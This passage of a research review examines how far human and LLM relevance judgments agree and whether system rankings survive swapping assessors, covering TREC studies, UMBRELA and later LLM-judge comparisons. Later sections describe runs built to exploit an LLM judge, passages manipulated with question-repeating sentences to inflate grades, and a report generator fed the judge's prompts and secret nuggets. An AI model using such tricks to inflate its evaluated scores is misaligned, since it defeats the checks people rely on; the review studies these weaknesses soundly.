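With 400 questions, B's false lead is twice the typical error, so it would probably pass an ordinary significance test. Wallis and Thom's seven queries correspond to the top row, where noise alone could easily explain a change in order.

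A preference acts as a shift rather than as noise when enough assessors share it. Suppose ten assessors label five questions each, and one of them favours B by 0.30. This adds only 0.03 to B's average, which is less than A's lead, and another assessor with the opposite preference might cancel it. If the same person labelled all 50 questions, B would win by 0.26. TREC therefore protects the ranking by dividing the questions among many assessors, even though only one person labels each question. This protection is lost when a single LLM judge labels everything.

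Voorhees gave three reasons for the stability. Scores are averages over many questions. Assessors mostly disagree about borderline documents, which systems tend to rank below the ones everybody accepts. And the measures depend on the relative positions of relevant and non-relevant documents, so changing some labels may have only a small effect on the overall score. Averaging evens out the noise. The other two factors keep any shift in scores small, but they don't guarantee that the shift is the same for every system.

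The 2012 reanalysis used the TREC-4 data to simulate second assessors in two ways. The first reversed labels at a fixed rate. The second made the chance of a reversal depend on how highly the runs had ranked the document. The second method predicted the systems' absolute scores much better, but it made their ranking less stable. The suggested explanation is that similar systems retrieve similar documents, so labels that depend on the systems' own rankings reinforce whole groups of systems.

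### Assessors who do change the order

The alternative assessors in Voorhees's experiments were all fairly well qualified. Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, compared three kinds of judge. "Gold standard" judges were experts in the search task who had written the questions, "silver standard" judges were experts who had not written them, and "bronze standard" judges were not experts and had not written the questions.

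Agreement between the groups was low, and their scores and rankings showed small but consistent differences. Bailey and colleagues concluded that bronze judges may not be an adequate substitute, because their labels changed how the systems performed relative to each other. The consistency of the differences matters more than their size, because differences that always go the same way don't average out.

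*The Effect of Assessor Errors on IR System Evaluation* (Carterette and Soboroff, 2010) simulated several kinds of systematic assessor error using methods from TREC's Million Query track, which collected a few labels for each of a very large number of questions. This design is sensible as long as the questions are the main source of variation, but organisers of such large collections are tempted to hire anonymous online workers, whose quality is hard to control. Average scores were robust to these errors, but the ranking of systems could change a lot. Liberal assessors, who accept too much, disrupted the ranking, while conservative assessors, who accept too little, left it stable.

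The difference probably arises because most documents in a pool are not relevant. In the TREC-4 pools, the original assessors accepted about 8% of documents. If 82 of 1,000 documents are relevant, a strict assessor who misses 30% of them still labels 57 documents relevant, all correctly. A generous assessor who finds all 82 but also accepts 10% of the other 918 adds 92 false ones, so more than half of the documents labelled relevant are wrong. A system that is good at finding these wrongly accepted documents will then gain on the others. Generous errors are therefore the more worrying kind for the LLM relevance judges described earlier, which tended to be generous.

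People can also introduce a system-specific shift by helping to produce the run. In one task in TREC's Legal track, teams put a lot of human effort into searching for documents relevant to a lawsuit. The searchers had to decide for themselves what counted as relevant, so a team whose interpretation matched the assessor's had an advantage. According to the 2012 reanalysis, the teams' relative scores changed considerably when the organisers corrected assessors' errors after appeals. Voorhees's reassurance was always stronger for automatic runs than for runs with this much human involvement.

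### Neural systems and short passages

The collections in Voorhees's study consisted mostly of news articles, and each question came with a paragraph explaining what would count as relevant. Many newer collections have short passages and search queries with no such explanation. Many systems now use a language model to estimate relevance, and developers have often trained these models on earlier labels or on the output of other models.

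Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated her experiment under these conditions. They used the passage collection from TREC's 2019 Deep Learning track, which has 43 Bing queries and four relevance grades. Eight retrieval researchers, two for each query, relabelled every passage that the original assessors had graded above the lowest level, plus a sample of those at the lowest level.

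Agreement was even lower than in the older studies. On the four-grade scale, kappa between the new labels and the original ones ranged from 0.11 to 0.19, depending on the group of queries. It rose to around 0.3 when Parry and colleagues reduced the grades to relevant and not relevant. With no description to go by, the researchers sometimes imagined different users. For a query about speech disorders caused by cerebral palsy, one pictured the sibling of a patient, and another pictured a medical reader who already knew all the definitions.

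The overall ranking again changed little. Parry and colleagues recombined the labels 10,000 times, as Voorhees had done, and found a mean tau of 0.897 with the original ranking. With only the new assessors' labels, tau was 0.879, which means about 6% of pairs were in a different order. Most systems had a lower nDCG@10 under the new labels, but a shared drop does not change the order.

The largest changes in rank were among rankers built on language models and smaller models trained to imitate them. Keyword-based systems mostly kept their places. RankGPT, a method that asks an OpenAI model to put passages in order, fell significantly when it used GPT-4o to reorder the results of a keyword search. Its rank was steadier when a neural system supplied the results. RankZephyr, a smaller model trained on the output of larger ones, often moved up. A tau over all systems partly hides these changes,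 because 29% of the runs in the original pool came from keyword-based or other traditional systems.

Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against the same labels have fitted some systems to one assessor's idea of relevance. That would be a system-specific shift, though the data don't prove it. But they attribute GPT-4o's fall to the known sensitivity of such rankers to the order of the passages they receive. Any system that ranks near the top under one set of labels can also be expected to fall somewhat under another, since it probably owes part of its position to luck.

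They also tested how well a person would do as a search engine, by sorting the passages by the new assessors' grades and scoring the result against the original labels. The best version, which used the average of the two assessors' grades, had an nDCG@10 of 0.81. The leading systems, RankZephyr and RankGPT, have reached 0.78 to 0.80. The differences between the best systems on this collection are now too small for the labels to measure. A system that scored 0.90 would match the original assessor better than other careful people do, and it's not obvious that users would benefit. Voorhees had found a similar limit in the TREC-4 data, of about 65% precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) at 65% recall (the share of relevant documents retrieved).

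### When the old reassurance holds

Leaving noise aside, A keeps its lead over B as long as the labels don't favour B by more than the true gap between them. The experiments support relying on this when several conditions hold together:

- The comparison uses average scores over dozens of questions, most of which have at least a handful of relevant documents. Burgin's results show how little it says about a single query. Voorhees thought that as few as 25 questions could be enough, but for a gap as small as the one in the table they are not.
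- The alternative assessors understand the task about equally well, and don't accept large numbers of irrelevant documents.
- They apply roughly the same standard. In a study of 2001, Voorhees had assessors separate highly relevant web pages from merely relevant ones, and the ranking of systems changed when only the highly relevant pages counted. Some systems were simply better at finding those.
- No system has a special connection to the assessor, whether through people who worked on both or through training on that assessor's labels.
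- The gap between the systems is larger than any difference in how the labels treat them. This is usually true of a good system and a bad one, and often doubtful for the two best.

None of this applies to absolute scores, which a shared shift changes directly.

The last condition is the hardest to judge in advance, but it can be checked with a second set of labels. Suppose relabelling lowers A's score by 0.10, B's by 0.09 and C's by 0.02. The comparison of A with B hardly changes. But C has gained 0.08 on A, so unless that gain is noise, any lead of less than 0.08 that A had over C depended on who did the labelling.

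## How closely do LLM relevance judgments match human ones?

An LLM judge can supply a second set of labels for every question in a collection, which would be too expensive for any evaluation campaign to collect from people. Most tests of these judges follow Voorhees's design, replacing the human labels with the LLM's and checking whether the ranking of systems changes. The ranking usually changes little, although LLM judges often disagree with human assessors on individual labels and tend to overrate relevance. The ranking is least reliable among the best systems.

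### What a relevance judge receives and returns

UMBRELA, the judge in the TREC 2024 comparison, is a prompt that goes to GPT-4o once for each passage. It contains the question, the passage and the same four grades that the human assessors used that year:

- 0: the passage has nothing to do with the question.
- 1: it seems related but contains no part of an answer.
- 2: it contains at least part of an answer, but the answer is unclear or buried in other material.
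- 3: it is devoted to the question and contains at least part of an answer.

The prompt then tells the model to consider what the searcher probably wants, how well the passage matches that, and how trustworthy the passage is. The model must weigh these and return only a single numeric grade.

For the question about climbing Kilimanjaro, the passage about glaciers should get a 1. The old travel page contains the answer, so it should get a 2 or 3, depending on whether the sentence about the mountain's height counts as other material. Trustworthiness is mentioned in the prompt but isn't part of the grade definitions, so it's unclear how much to lower a page's grade for wrongly placing the mountain in Kenya. Two careful people could also disagree about this, but they could at least explain their grades.

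### The first comparisons

In early 2023, Faggioli and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 relabel the runs from TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track. The resulting ranking had a tau of 0.86 with the human one. Clarke and Dietz recount that Faggioli's team still argued strongly against abandoning human assessment. The team worried about unknown biases and about LLMs evaluating other LLMs' output, but its main objection was that "LLMs are not people", while search engines exist to serve people.

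Later that year, Thomas and colleagues revealed that Microsoft's search engine Bing had been using LLM labels since late 2022 for most of its offline metrics, together with labels from human experts. They reported that LLMs were as accurate as human labellers for evaluating systems. Their published test used an in-house version of GPT-4 on a TREC collection from 2004. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* points out two weaknesses of this test. The model might have seen the collection's public labels in training, and outsiders couldn't use the model to check the result. UMBRELA is an open-source reproduction of the Bing method that runs on a publicly available model. (The name stands for "UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor".)

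### TREC 2024

The organisers of TREC's 2024 RAG track tested UMBRELA on questions whose labels could not have been in its training data. They took new questions from Bing's search logs shortly before the submission deadline. Nineteen teams, including the organisers, submitted 77 retrieval runs for 301 questions, and the organisers obtained labels in four ways:

- Fully manual: assessors labelled the pool in the usual way, for 27 questions.
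- Filtered: UMBRELA removed the passages it graded 0, and assessors labelled the rest without seeing its grades, for 29 questions.
- Post-edited: UMBRELA removed the same kind of passages, but assessors saw its grades for the rest and could change them, for 30 questions.
- Fully automatic: UMBRELA labelled the pools for all 301 questions.

The main comparison uses the 27 questions that have both fully manual and fully automatic labels. The table gives the tau between the rankings of runs under the two sets of labels, first with each run's score averaged over the questions, then for a typical single question. Recall@100 is recall over a run's first 100 passages.

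| Measure | Tau, scores averaged over questions | Average tau on single questions |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@20 | 0.89 | 0.55 |
| nDCG@100 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Recall@100 | 0.93 | 0.83 |

Under nDCG@20, human and LLM labels put about 22% of pairs of runs in a different order on a typical question, but only 5.5% when scores are averaged across questions. Agreement is higher on measures that cover more passages, probably in part because the organisers pooled only the top 20 passages from each run. Many passages further down therefore have no label and count as irrelevant in both rankings.

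The organisers concluded that UMBRELA's labels can replace fully manual ones for measuring how effective runs are. Using UMBRELA's labels changed the ranking of runs about as much as switching to a different group of human labellers does. Parry and colleagues had found a tau of 0.88 with new human labels. But no second person labelled the TREC 2024 questions, and the organisers call this a missing point of reference.

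They also concluded that the two hybrid methods had no obvious benefit, because the hybrid rankings were no closer to the fully manual ranking than UMBRELA's was. The evidence for this conclusion is weaker. Each hybrid ranking used a different set of questions from the manual one, so differences between questions may have hidden an improvement. The test also assumes that unaided assessors are correct. If UMBRELA's grades helped assessors avoid mistakes, the labels would improve but might also differ more from the unaided ones.

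### The top of the ranking

Clarke and Dietz accepted the overall correlation but not the conclusion. They pointed to the tau of 0.51 among the 20 best runs, and found a tau of 0.56 among the best 15. The run ranked first using UMBRELA's judgments was fifth using the assessors', and the assessors' top run was sixth using UMBRELA's.

One run ranked fifth under UMBRELA's judgments but 28th under the assessors', because its makers had designed it to exploit an LLM judge. That run can't explain the tau of 0.51, which was calculated only on the assessors' top 20 runs.

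Noise could explain part of the disagreement. The best runs have similar scores, and as Clarke and Dietz note, people labelled only 27 questions and the study gave no error bars. A second group of assessors might have reordered many of the same pairs, so the result doesn't show that UMBRELA is worse than another person at telling the best systems apart. Still, the high overall tau is no evidence that UMBRELA can do this, and human labels for 27 questions may not be enough to do it either.

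### TREC 2025

The 2025 track used longer questions and the 0–4 scale that counts sub-questions. The organisers replaced GPT-4o with an ensemble of GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 32B and two sizes of GPT-OSS. Like the human assessors, these models received the list of sub-questions. Upadhyay and colleagues compared the ensemble's labels with the assessors' on 46 runs and 22 questions. They found high correlations for average scores but much more scatter on single questions. They call the ensemble a reliable substitute for whole runs.

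Their published nDCG@30 scores make it possible to repeat Clarke and Dietz's check. Counting the reversed pairs gives a tau of 0.92 over all 46 runs, 0.81 over the top 20 by human labels, and 0.51 over the top ten. The same two runs rank first and second under both sets of labels. Below them, hltcoe-searcher drops from fourth under the assessors' labels to eighth under the models', while ret-gemma rises from ninth to fifth. The assessors' scores for the runs in fourth to ninth place are within 0.013 of each other, and 22 questions are too few to order runs that close, whether people or models do the labelling.

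The same track had a separate task in which groups submitted relevance labels instead of search results. Upadhyay and colleagues report "agreement fractions" of 0.30 to 0.34 for the best of the 36 entries and conclude that agreement with the assessors was limited. These fractions seem to be the share of passage pairs that the model and the assessor put in the same order, so 0.34 probably doesn't mean that 34% of the grades were identical. The track overview gives no formula, but it describes the comparison as covering "pairwise agreement, ties, and disagreements".

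The numbers also fit poorly with identical grades. One entry using GPT-4.1 has a fraction of 0.21 and a kappa of 0.19. If 21% of its grades matched, the formula for kappa implies that only about 2.5% would have matched by chance:

(0.21 − 0.025) / (1 − 0.025) = 0.19

With five grades, chance agreement can be this low only if the model and the assessors hardly ever use the same grades. If the fraction counts pairs, and ties are a separate category, even a perfect copy of the assessors' labels would score below 1, because many passages share a grade. The fraction therefore can't be compared with agreement rates from other studies.

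The kappas, which are easier to interpret, were low. The highest was 0.21, for GPT-OSS 120B at its medium reasoning setting. One of the organisers' entries, which NIST's *TREC 2025 Proceedings* (2025) describe as a majority vote over variants of UMBRELA, had 0.18. Gemini 2.5 Pro had 0.15 and GPT-5 had 0.10, so stronger models did not reliably agree better with the assessors. More reasoning didn't reliably help either, since GPT-OSS 120B's kappa fell to 0.12 at the high setting.

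People do not necessarily do better at this task than a kappa of 0.2, which would be worryingly low in many fields. In Parry and colleagues' study, the researchers' kappa with the original assessors was at most 0.19, though on a different collection and scale.

### Too generous, mostly

In the fully manual part of the TREC 2024 data, UMBRELA and the assessors both gave the top grade of 3 to 263 passages. UMBRELA also gave a 3 to another 384 that the assessors graded 2. The organisers attribute some of UMBRELA's higher grades to inferences that an assessor would not make. For example, one question was about what Marius changed in the Roman empire, and one passage described him accurately through clues without naming him. UMBRELA gave the passage a 3, but the assessor marked it irrelevant.

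Some disagreements were about what the question meant. For a question about disposing of electronic devices, UMBRELA gave the top grade to a passage on recycling batteries and light bulbs, but the assessor gave it 0. In other cases the assessor seems to have been wrong. For a question about high cancer rates on "the east coast", presumably of the United States, the assessor gave the top grade to a passage about people of Eastern European Jewish heritage. UMBRELA rejected it, and the organisers agreed.

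In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured this tendency in four small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters: Llama 3.2, Gemma 3, Mistral and Qwen3. The models judged passages from two TREC collections, using variants of the UMBRELA prompt. Depending on the model and collection, they graded 45% to 67% of passages higher than the human assessors did, and only 5% to 12% lower. Most of these errors were small. The models often moved an irrelevant passage up to one of the middle grades but rarely gave it the highest. When they only had to choose between relevant and not relevant, they overrated 19% to 45% of passages.

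The models' confidence did not help find the errors. Qwen3 gave its label an average probability of 0.977 when it correctly accepted a passage from the 2019 collection and 0.976 when it wrongly accepted one. A human who reviewed only the low-confidence labels would miss most of the mistakes.

Yu and colleagues also asked the judges which of two passages was more relevant, then asked again with the order reversed. The judge changed its choice in 24% to 45% of cases. When it chose the same passage both times, it agreed with the assessors' preference 85% to 93% of the time. The judges seldom preferred the worse passage both times, and more often failed to distinguish it from the better one.

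Not every judge is generous in this way. *LLMs as Assessors* (Saha, Mitra and Dutta, 2026) tested three models on Wikipedia articles that people had labelled for INEX, an evaluation campaign for retrieving parts of documents. The table shows the results for the 2009 collection. The irrelevant articles are ones that retrieval systems had ranked in the top 100.

| Judge | Relevant articles accepted | Irrelevant articles rejected |
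|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90% | 30% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61% | 78% |
| GPT-4o mini | 57% | 81% |

Llama accepted nearly everything. Saha and colleagues call the two OpenAI models too strict because they missed around 40% of the relevant articles. But a judge that misses many relevant documents can still accept too many overall. Suppose 80 of 1,000 documents are relevant, about the proportion in the TREC-4 pools. GPT-4o mini would accept about 45 of the 80. It wrongly accepted 10% of the irrelevant articles ranked much lower, between 700 and 800. Even at that rate, it would accept about 95 of the 920 irrelevant documents, for a total of about 140 instead of 80.

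### Four experts instead of one

It's hard to tell a judge's mistake from a legitimate difference of opinion when each document has only one human label. Fernandes, Castro and colleagues (2026), in *NORMASTCU*, had more than one. They built a Brazilian Portuguese collection from the regulations of Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts. Four of the court's auditors, who knew the documents well, independently graded the results for 46 queries as irrelevant, partially relevant or relevant. In February 2026, DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5 mini and Sabiazinho-4, a Brazilian Portuguese model, graded the same 812 query-document pairs. Each model used two prompts, one asking only for a grade and one asking for a short justification first.

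In 360 cases, every expert who labelled the pair judged it irrelevant. DeepSeek rejected about 77% of these pairs, but GPT-5 mini rejected only 51% to 53%. Differences between individual experts can't explain GPT-5 mini's low rate, because the experts agreed on these pairs. GPT-5 mini either misread many of the documents or applied a much looser standard than any of the four experts. However, the LLM judges had only the text of each document, while the experts also had its title and summary.

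On this collection, experts agreed with each other (weighted kappa of 0.55 to 0.73) more than they agreed with the LLMs (0.32 to 0.53). The LLMs agreed with each other even more (0.63 to 0.91), although the 0.91 comes from the same model with two different prompts. Models that agree with each other more than with people probably share some of their errors, so a second LLM is a weaker check than a second person.

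Fernandes and colleagues then ranked 15 retrieval systems with each set of labels, using nDCG@10 and three simpler measures. MRR (mean reciprocal rank) depends only on how high the first relevant document appears. P@10 and R@10 are precision and recall over the first ten documents. The reference ranking came from the average of the experts' grades, and the table gives each ranking's tau with it.

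| Measure | Six sets of LLM labels | Four individual experts |
|---|---|---|
| nDCG@10 | 0.81–0.92 | 0.54–0.94 |
| MRR | 0.83–0.94 | 0.77–0.92 |
| P@10 | 0.79–0.87 | 0.67–0.90 |
| R@10 | 0.77–0.85 | 0.16–0.92 |

The judges did better on the two measures that take position into account. P@10 and R@10 give a wrongly accepted document in tenth place as much credit as a relevant one in first place, so a judge that accepts too many documents probably distorts them more. The collection has only about 6.5 relevant or partially relevant documents per query, which makes R@10 unstable.

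Fernandes and colleagues point out that some LLM rankings were closer to the reference than those of individual experts, but missing labels may explain much of the gap. The two experts with a tau of 0.54 had each left around 90 or 100 pairs unlabelled. The two who labelled nearly everything had 0.92 and 0.94 on nDCG@10, as good as the best LLM or better. On MRR, though, one of them had only 0.85, while GPT-5 mini had 0.94. The experts also have an advantage because each expert's own grades are part of the reference. Eight of the 15 systems were variants of the same keyword method, so these figures may not hold for a more varied set of systems.

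The judge with the most accurate grades produced the worst ranking of the systems. With the prompt that asked only for a grade, DeepSeek's grades averaged 0.08 above the experts' on the 0–2 scale, but its tau on nDCG@10 was 0.81, the lowest of the six. Sabiazinho-4's grades with justifications averaged 0.52 too high, but its tau was 0.92. Its inflated grades must have raised the systems' scores more evenly.

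### Right for the right reason?

An LLM judge may correctly label a document relevant but base that judgment on an irrelevant passage. Saha and colleagues could check for this because INEX's assessors had highlighted the relevant text in each article. They gave the models six worked examples and asked them to extract the relevant parts of articles that people had already judged relevant.

On the 2009 collection, with the examples that gave it the best precision, GPT-4.1 mini extracted 72% of the text people had highlighted, and about 62% of what it extracted was in those highlights. Llama 3.1 8B tended to select too much. With one set of examples, it extracted more than half of the article 81% of the time. Both models had more trouble when the relevant text was in several separate places or made up a small part of a long article. With one set of examples, GPT-4.1 mini replied that there was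 no relevant information when given 340 of the 4,858 relevant articles.

These results show that the models often point to different evidence than people do. They are less informative about why a model accepts a document, because Saha and colleagues collected the verdicts and the extracts with separate prompts, so an extract may not contain what led to the verdict. There is also little information on how closely two INEX assessors would have agreed about what to highlight.

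Yu and colleagues tested the causes more directly by adding one sentence to the beginning of passages that both the assessors and the model had rejected. For the question "do goldfish grow", one version of the sentence answered it without using the words "goldfish" or "grow". Another mentioned both words as an example of word grouping but didn't answer the question. A third repeated the question.

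A passage with a clear answer at the start should get at least a 2, but most models gave the first version 1 or 2. Adding the meaningless sentence with the right words raised some models' grades. When the added sentence was the question itself, Gemma gave most of the irrelevant passages the highest grade, while Mistral and Qwen3 were relatively robust. Shortening a passage tended to lower its grade, even when another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, had checked that the meaning was the same. These are small models, and larger ones may be harder to fool, but the experiment shows that a judge can grade a passage highly for words that have no bearing on the answer.

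### Labels, rankings and scores

None of these judges can dependably replace a careful expert for individual labels. In the Brazilian results, GPT-5 mini accepted about half of the documents that every expert had rejected. The low kappas at TREC are weaker evidence, because people also agree poorly there. If a developer uses such a judge to decide which passages a chatbot may answer from, many irrelevant ones will probably get through.

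Rankings of retrieval systems are much more reliable. When scores are averaged over a few dozen questions, LLM labels separate good systems from poor ones about as well as labels from a different group of human assessors would. This has held for GPT-4o in 2024, for the ensemble in 2025 and, with nDCG, for most of the judges in the Brazilian study. That is enough for a team to discard the weaker half of its candidates. To choose between the best few, the team needs more questions and human labels for at least some of those questions.

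The share of passages or documents rated relevant depends heavily on the judge. In the TREC 2024 pools, human assessors marked 26% of passages as containing at least part of an answer, and UMBRELA marked 33%. In the Brazilian collection, 37% of documents were at least partially relevant by the experts' averaged grades, compared with 48% to 74% by the LLM judges' grades.

nDCG partly hides this generosity, because it divides each score by the best score possible with the same labels. In TREC 2025, nearly all runs had slightly lower nDCG@30 scores with the models' labels than with the assessors'. The difference was 0.02 for the best run and 0.06 for a run in the middle of the table. In TREC 2024, one run scored 0.81 with UMBRELA and 0.63 with the assessors. A relevance score from an LLM judge can therefore be too high or too low, and subtracting a fixed amount won't correct it.

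## What happens when a system uses its judge or is tuned to it?

An LLM judge that grades passages for an evaluation can also choose passages for a search engine or remove unsupported sentences from a draft answer. If a developer uses the same judge in a system and in its evaluation, the evaluation becomes circular, because the judge is grading its own choices. In the experiments so far, building a judge into a system has often improved the system, but has raised its score much more than its quality.

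### The ceiling argument

Soboroff argues that retrieval and evaluation are the same problem, because a search engine and an LLM judge both predict which documents are relevant to a question. An evaluation scores the search engine's predictions against the judge's and treats the judge's as the truth. One could equally treat the search engine's predictions as the truth and measure the judge's "effectiveness" against them.

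The judge's labels therefore set a ceiling. A run that ranks every passage the judge accepted above every passage it rejected gets the highest possible score. Suppose a system's top result for the Kilimanjaro question is a climber's diary that starts at the foot of the mountain on a Monday and ends there on the Saturday. The diary answers the question, but a judge might reject it because it never states a number of days, and the system would lose credit for finding it. A system that is better than its judge must disagree with it somewhere, and those disagreements lower its score. Soboroff expects this to hurt new models most, since they will find relevant documents that an older judge missed.

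Soboroff acknowledges that human labels impose the same kind of ceiling, but he accepts it because search engines are meant to understand documents as well as people do.

Poor relevance labels can make the best systems look like the worst, as Soboroff and two colleagues showed in an experiment published in 2001. They picked documents at random from TREC's pools and labelled them relevant. Aslam and Savell later explained that the random labels favoured documents that many systems had retrieved, so the scores measured popularity. This penalised the best systems, which had succeeded by finding documents that the others missed.

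Soboroff's proof is only about the highest possible score, though, and doesn't show that a better system will rank below a worse one. That depends on how many mistakes each system shares with the judge. Suppose a judge sorts 100 passages into relevant and irrelevant and gets 10 of them wrong. The table shows how four systems would score against the judge's labels.

| System | Mistakes | Mistakes shared with the judge | True accuracy | Accuracy by the judge's labels |
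|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 95% | 87% |
| B | 10 | 1 | 90% | 82% |
| C | 15 | 8 | 85% | 91% |
| Copy of the judge | 10 | 10 | 90% | 100% |

The judge correctly ranks A above B, even though A is better than the judge, because neither system shares many of the judge's mistakes. But it also ranks C, the worst of the four, above A. Shared mistakes produce the system-specific shift described earlier.

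### Stronger and better-informed judges

The argument is much weaker if the judge is accurate enough. In the example, a judge that got only 1 passage in 100 wrong couldn't change any system's measured accuracy by more than one point, so it would correctly rank any two systems whose true accuracies were more than two points apart.

A more capable model is not necessarily a more accurate relevance judge, as GPT-5's low kappa in TREC 2025 suggests. Soboroff points out that anyone with an excellent judge would want to use it as the search engine. A model may be cheap enough to grade a test collection but too slow to read a hundred passages for every search, though he considers that a temporary engineering problem.

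Some evidence from question answering supports the ceiling argument. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used each model's own answers as the key for grading other models. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, especially those from the same provider, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. This is close to the situation Soboroff describes, but a judge that doesn't use its own answers as the key may recognise a correct answer it couldn't have produced. Still, *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) found that models that solved more problems were also more accurate judges. It tested 11 open models on mathematics, factual questions and programming, and the correlations were between 0.71 and 0.90.

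Soboroff makes an exception for judges with information that the systems lack. In 2007, Büttcher and colleagues trained a classifier on a collection's human labels, then used it to label more documents for the same questions. *Topic-Specific Classifiers are Better Relevance Judges than Prompted LLMs* (2025) applies the idea to modern rankers, fitting a small add-on to one assessor's labels for one question. The resulting judges significantly outperformed prompted LLMs when labels were needed far down the results. They also did better on the top ten results, but the difference wasn't always significant. A grounding judge usually lacks this advantage, because it reads the same passages that the system wrote from.

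### Turning a judge into a ranker

Meng, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Re-Rankers as Relevance Judges*, tested whether retrieval and evaluation are interchangeable in practice. They used eight re-rankers, models that reorder the results of a faster search, as judges on five years of TREC data. The re-rankers matched or beat UMBRELA, running on GPT-4o, in roughly 40% to 50% of comparisons. On the 2022 data, for example, a re-ranker with 14 billion parameters ranked the runs with a tau of 0.94 with the human ranking, compared with 0.91 for UMBRELA.

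Each of these judges also tended to give its highest scores to its own re-ranker. The re-ranker sorts passages by its relevance score, and the judge made from it in effect splits the same scores into relevant and irrelevant, so the judge will always rate that order as ideal. The judges also favoured other re-rankers from the same family, which follows less directly from how the judges are built. A judge built on the 7-billion-parameter version of RankLLaMA ranked that version first and the 13-billion version second, while the judge built on the larger version ranked them the other way round.

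Clarke and Dietz describe two runs that a University of Waterloo team submitted to TREC 2024. The first, uwc1, is the run mentioned earlier that ranked 5th by UMBRELA's labels but 28th by the assessors'. To make it, the team pooled the top 20 passages from 15 preliminary runs, had GPT-4o grade them, and then had it compare the best ones in pairs. The team's prompt was different from UMBRELA's, so exploiting a judge doesn't require an exact copy of it.

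The other run, uwc2, reordered the organisers' baseline using an LLM's relevance grades. The reordering raised the baseline from 7th to 3rd place by UMBRELA's labels and from 9th to 4th by the assessors', so using an LLM judge as a ranker can produce a real improvement.

Clarke and Dietz then simulated what would happen if everyone did this. They reordered every submitted run by UMBRELA's labels and scored the results with the same labels. The table shows the tau between the resulting system ranking and the human ranking, counting only the systems that were best by human labels.

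| Systems included | Original runs | After reordering by UMBRELA's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Top 60 | about 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Top 20 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Top 15 | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Top 10 | not reported | 0.38 |
| Top 5 | not reported | −0.40 |

The negative tau comes from only five systems, which make ten pairs, seven of them in the wrong order. Among the top 20, most of the disagreement existed before the reordering. The reordering also made the systems more alike, and smaller differences are harder to detect with 27 questions, so some of the fall in tau is probably noise.

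Twelve systems scored above 0.95 by UMBRELA's labels but only 0.68 to 0.72 by the assessors' labels. Someone who saw only the automatic scores would think these systems were almost perfect. Still, the reordering consistently improved the runs by human labels too, so a developer who cared about users would have been right to adopt it.

The simulation is an extreme case because the system and the evaluation used the same labels, including any random errors. A team that ran a similar prompt on another model would share fewer of the judge's mistakes.

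### Do LLM judges favour LLM rankers?

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) looked for a more general bias. They compared rankers built on language models with "oracle" rankings, made by sorting keyword search results by TREC's human labels. They also damaged some oracles by swapping good results with bad ones. The judges were Google's Gemini models, using a version of the UMBRELA prompt. The table gives some nDCG@10 scores for the 2019 Deep Learning questions.

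| Ranking | Human labels | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.506 | 0.712 |
| RankT5, a ranker trained on labelled data | 0.731 | 0.916 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, comparing passages in pairs | 0.747 | 0.947 |
| Oracle with its first and last results swapped | 0.803 | 0.836 |
| Undamaged oracle | 0.892 | 0.864 |

Both of these oracles beat every LLM-based ranker when scored with human labels, but lost to every one of them when scored with Gemini 1.5 Pro's labels. The effect extended beyond Gemini's own rankings, since RankT5 uses T5, an older Google model. Balog and colleagues call this a clear and substantial bias towards LLM-based rankers.

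The size of the bias is difficult to judge from this comparison, because the oracles are circular too. Balog and colleagues built them from the same human labels they used for scoring, so the undamaged oracle had the best score those labels allow for the retrieved passages. Other assessors would probably have scored it lower, because the new assessors' labels in Parry and colleagues' study of the same questions differed considerably from the original ones. A fairer test would have new assessors score both the oracles and the LLM-based rankers.

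Balog and colleagues also tested whether the judge favours text written by an LLM. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote the passages in 4,000 question-passage pairs, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded both versions. The rewritten passages got slightly more low grades than the originals. This suggests that LLM judges can favour passages an LLM has selected without favouring text an LLM has written, although the test covers only one pair of closely related models.

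### When developers know how the judge works

Generated answers offer more ways to exploit a judge than ranked lists do. *Insider Knowledge* (Dietz, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied such answers using Crucible, a system that writes reports with citations. The judge, Auto-ARGUE, ran on Llama 3.3 70B, a 2024 model. It checks whether the cited documents support each sentence and whether the report covers a set of "nuggets", which are questions with their accepted answers. One such question is what the lawsuits over the weedkiller Roundup allege. TREC assessors wrote the nuggets for the 19 report requests without help from an LLM. As long as the nuggets stay secret, they are a good example of information that a judge has and the systems lack.

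Dietz and colleagues tested what happens when a system has access to such secrets. First they gave Crucible the judge's prompts, so that it could discard sentences the judge would reject. Filtering out unsupported citations raised the automatic citation score by 18% to 20%. Then they gave Crucible the assessors' nuggets, which raised nugget coverage by 44% to 59%. With both the prompts and the nuggets, Crucible could score between 0.97 and 0.99 on coverage, conciseness, relevance and citation support.

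Dietz and colleagues don't consider these scores real achievements. They compared two reports on one topic, one from the basic system and one from the version with inside knowledge, and disagreed about which contained more relevant facts. One team member did find the second report's citations more faithful.

A system's nuggets can match an assessor's even when nothing has leaked. Crucible sometimes generated the same nugget as an assessor, because a topic has only so many obvious questions. Dietz and colleagues expect more overlap when an LLM drafts the nuggets and people only check them, since the systems may use a similar LLM.

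The team also entered versions of Crucible in TREC 2025. In a task with automatic scoring, filtering citations raised support from 0.83 to 0.99, and the filtered versions all scored between 0.97 and 0.99. In the RAG track, where people checked the citations, the team's methods scored between 0.59 and 0.80. The two sets of scores aren't directly comparable because the tasks differed, but the automatic scores barely differed between the filtered versions.

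Filtering with the judge can improve an answer while ruining the measurement. Suppose a system writes 100 sentences, of which 80 are supported. The judge passes 90% of the supported sentences and half of the unsupported ones, so it passes 72 + 10 = 82 sentences.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 100 | 82 |
| Truly supported | 80% | 88% |
| Supported according to the same judge | 82% | 100% |
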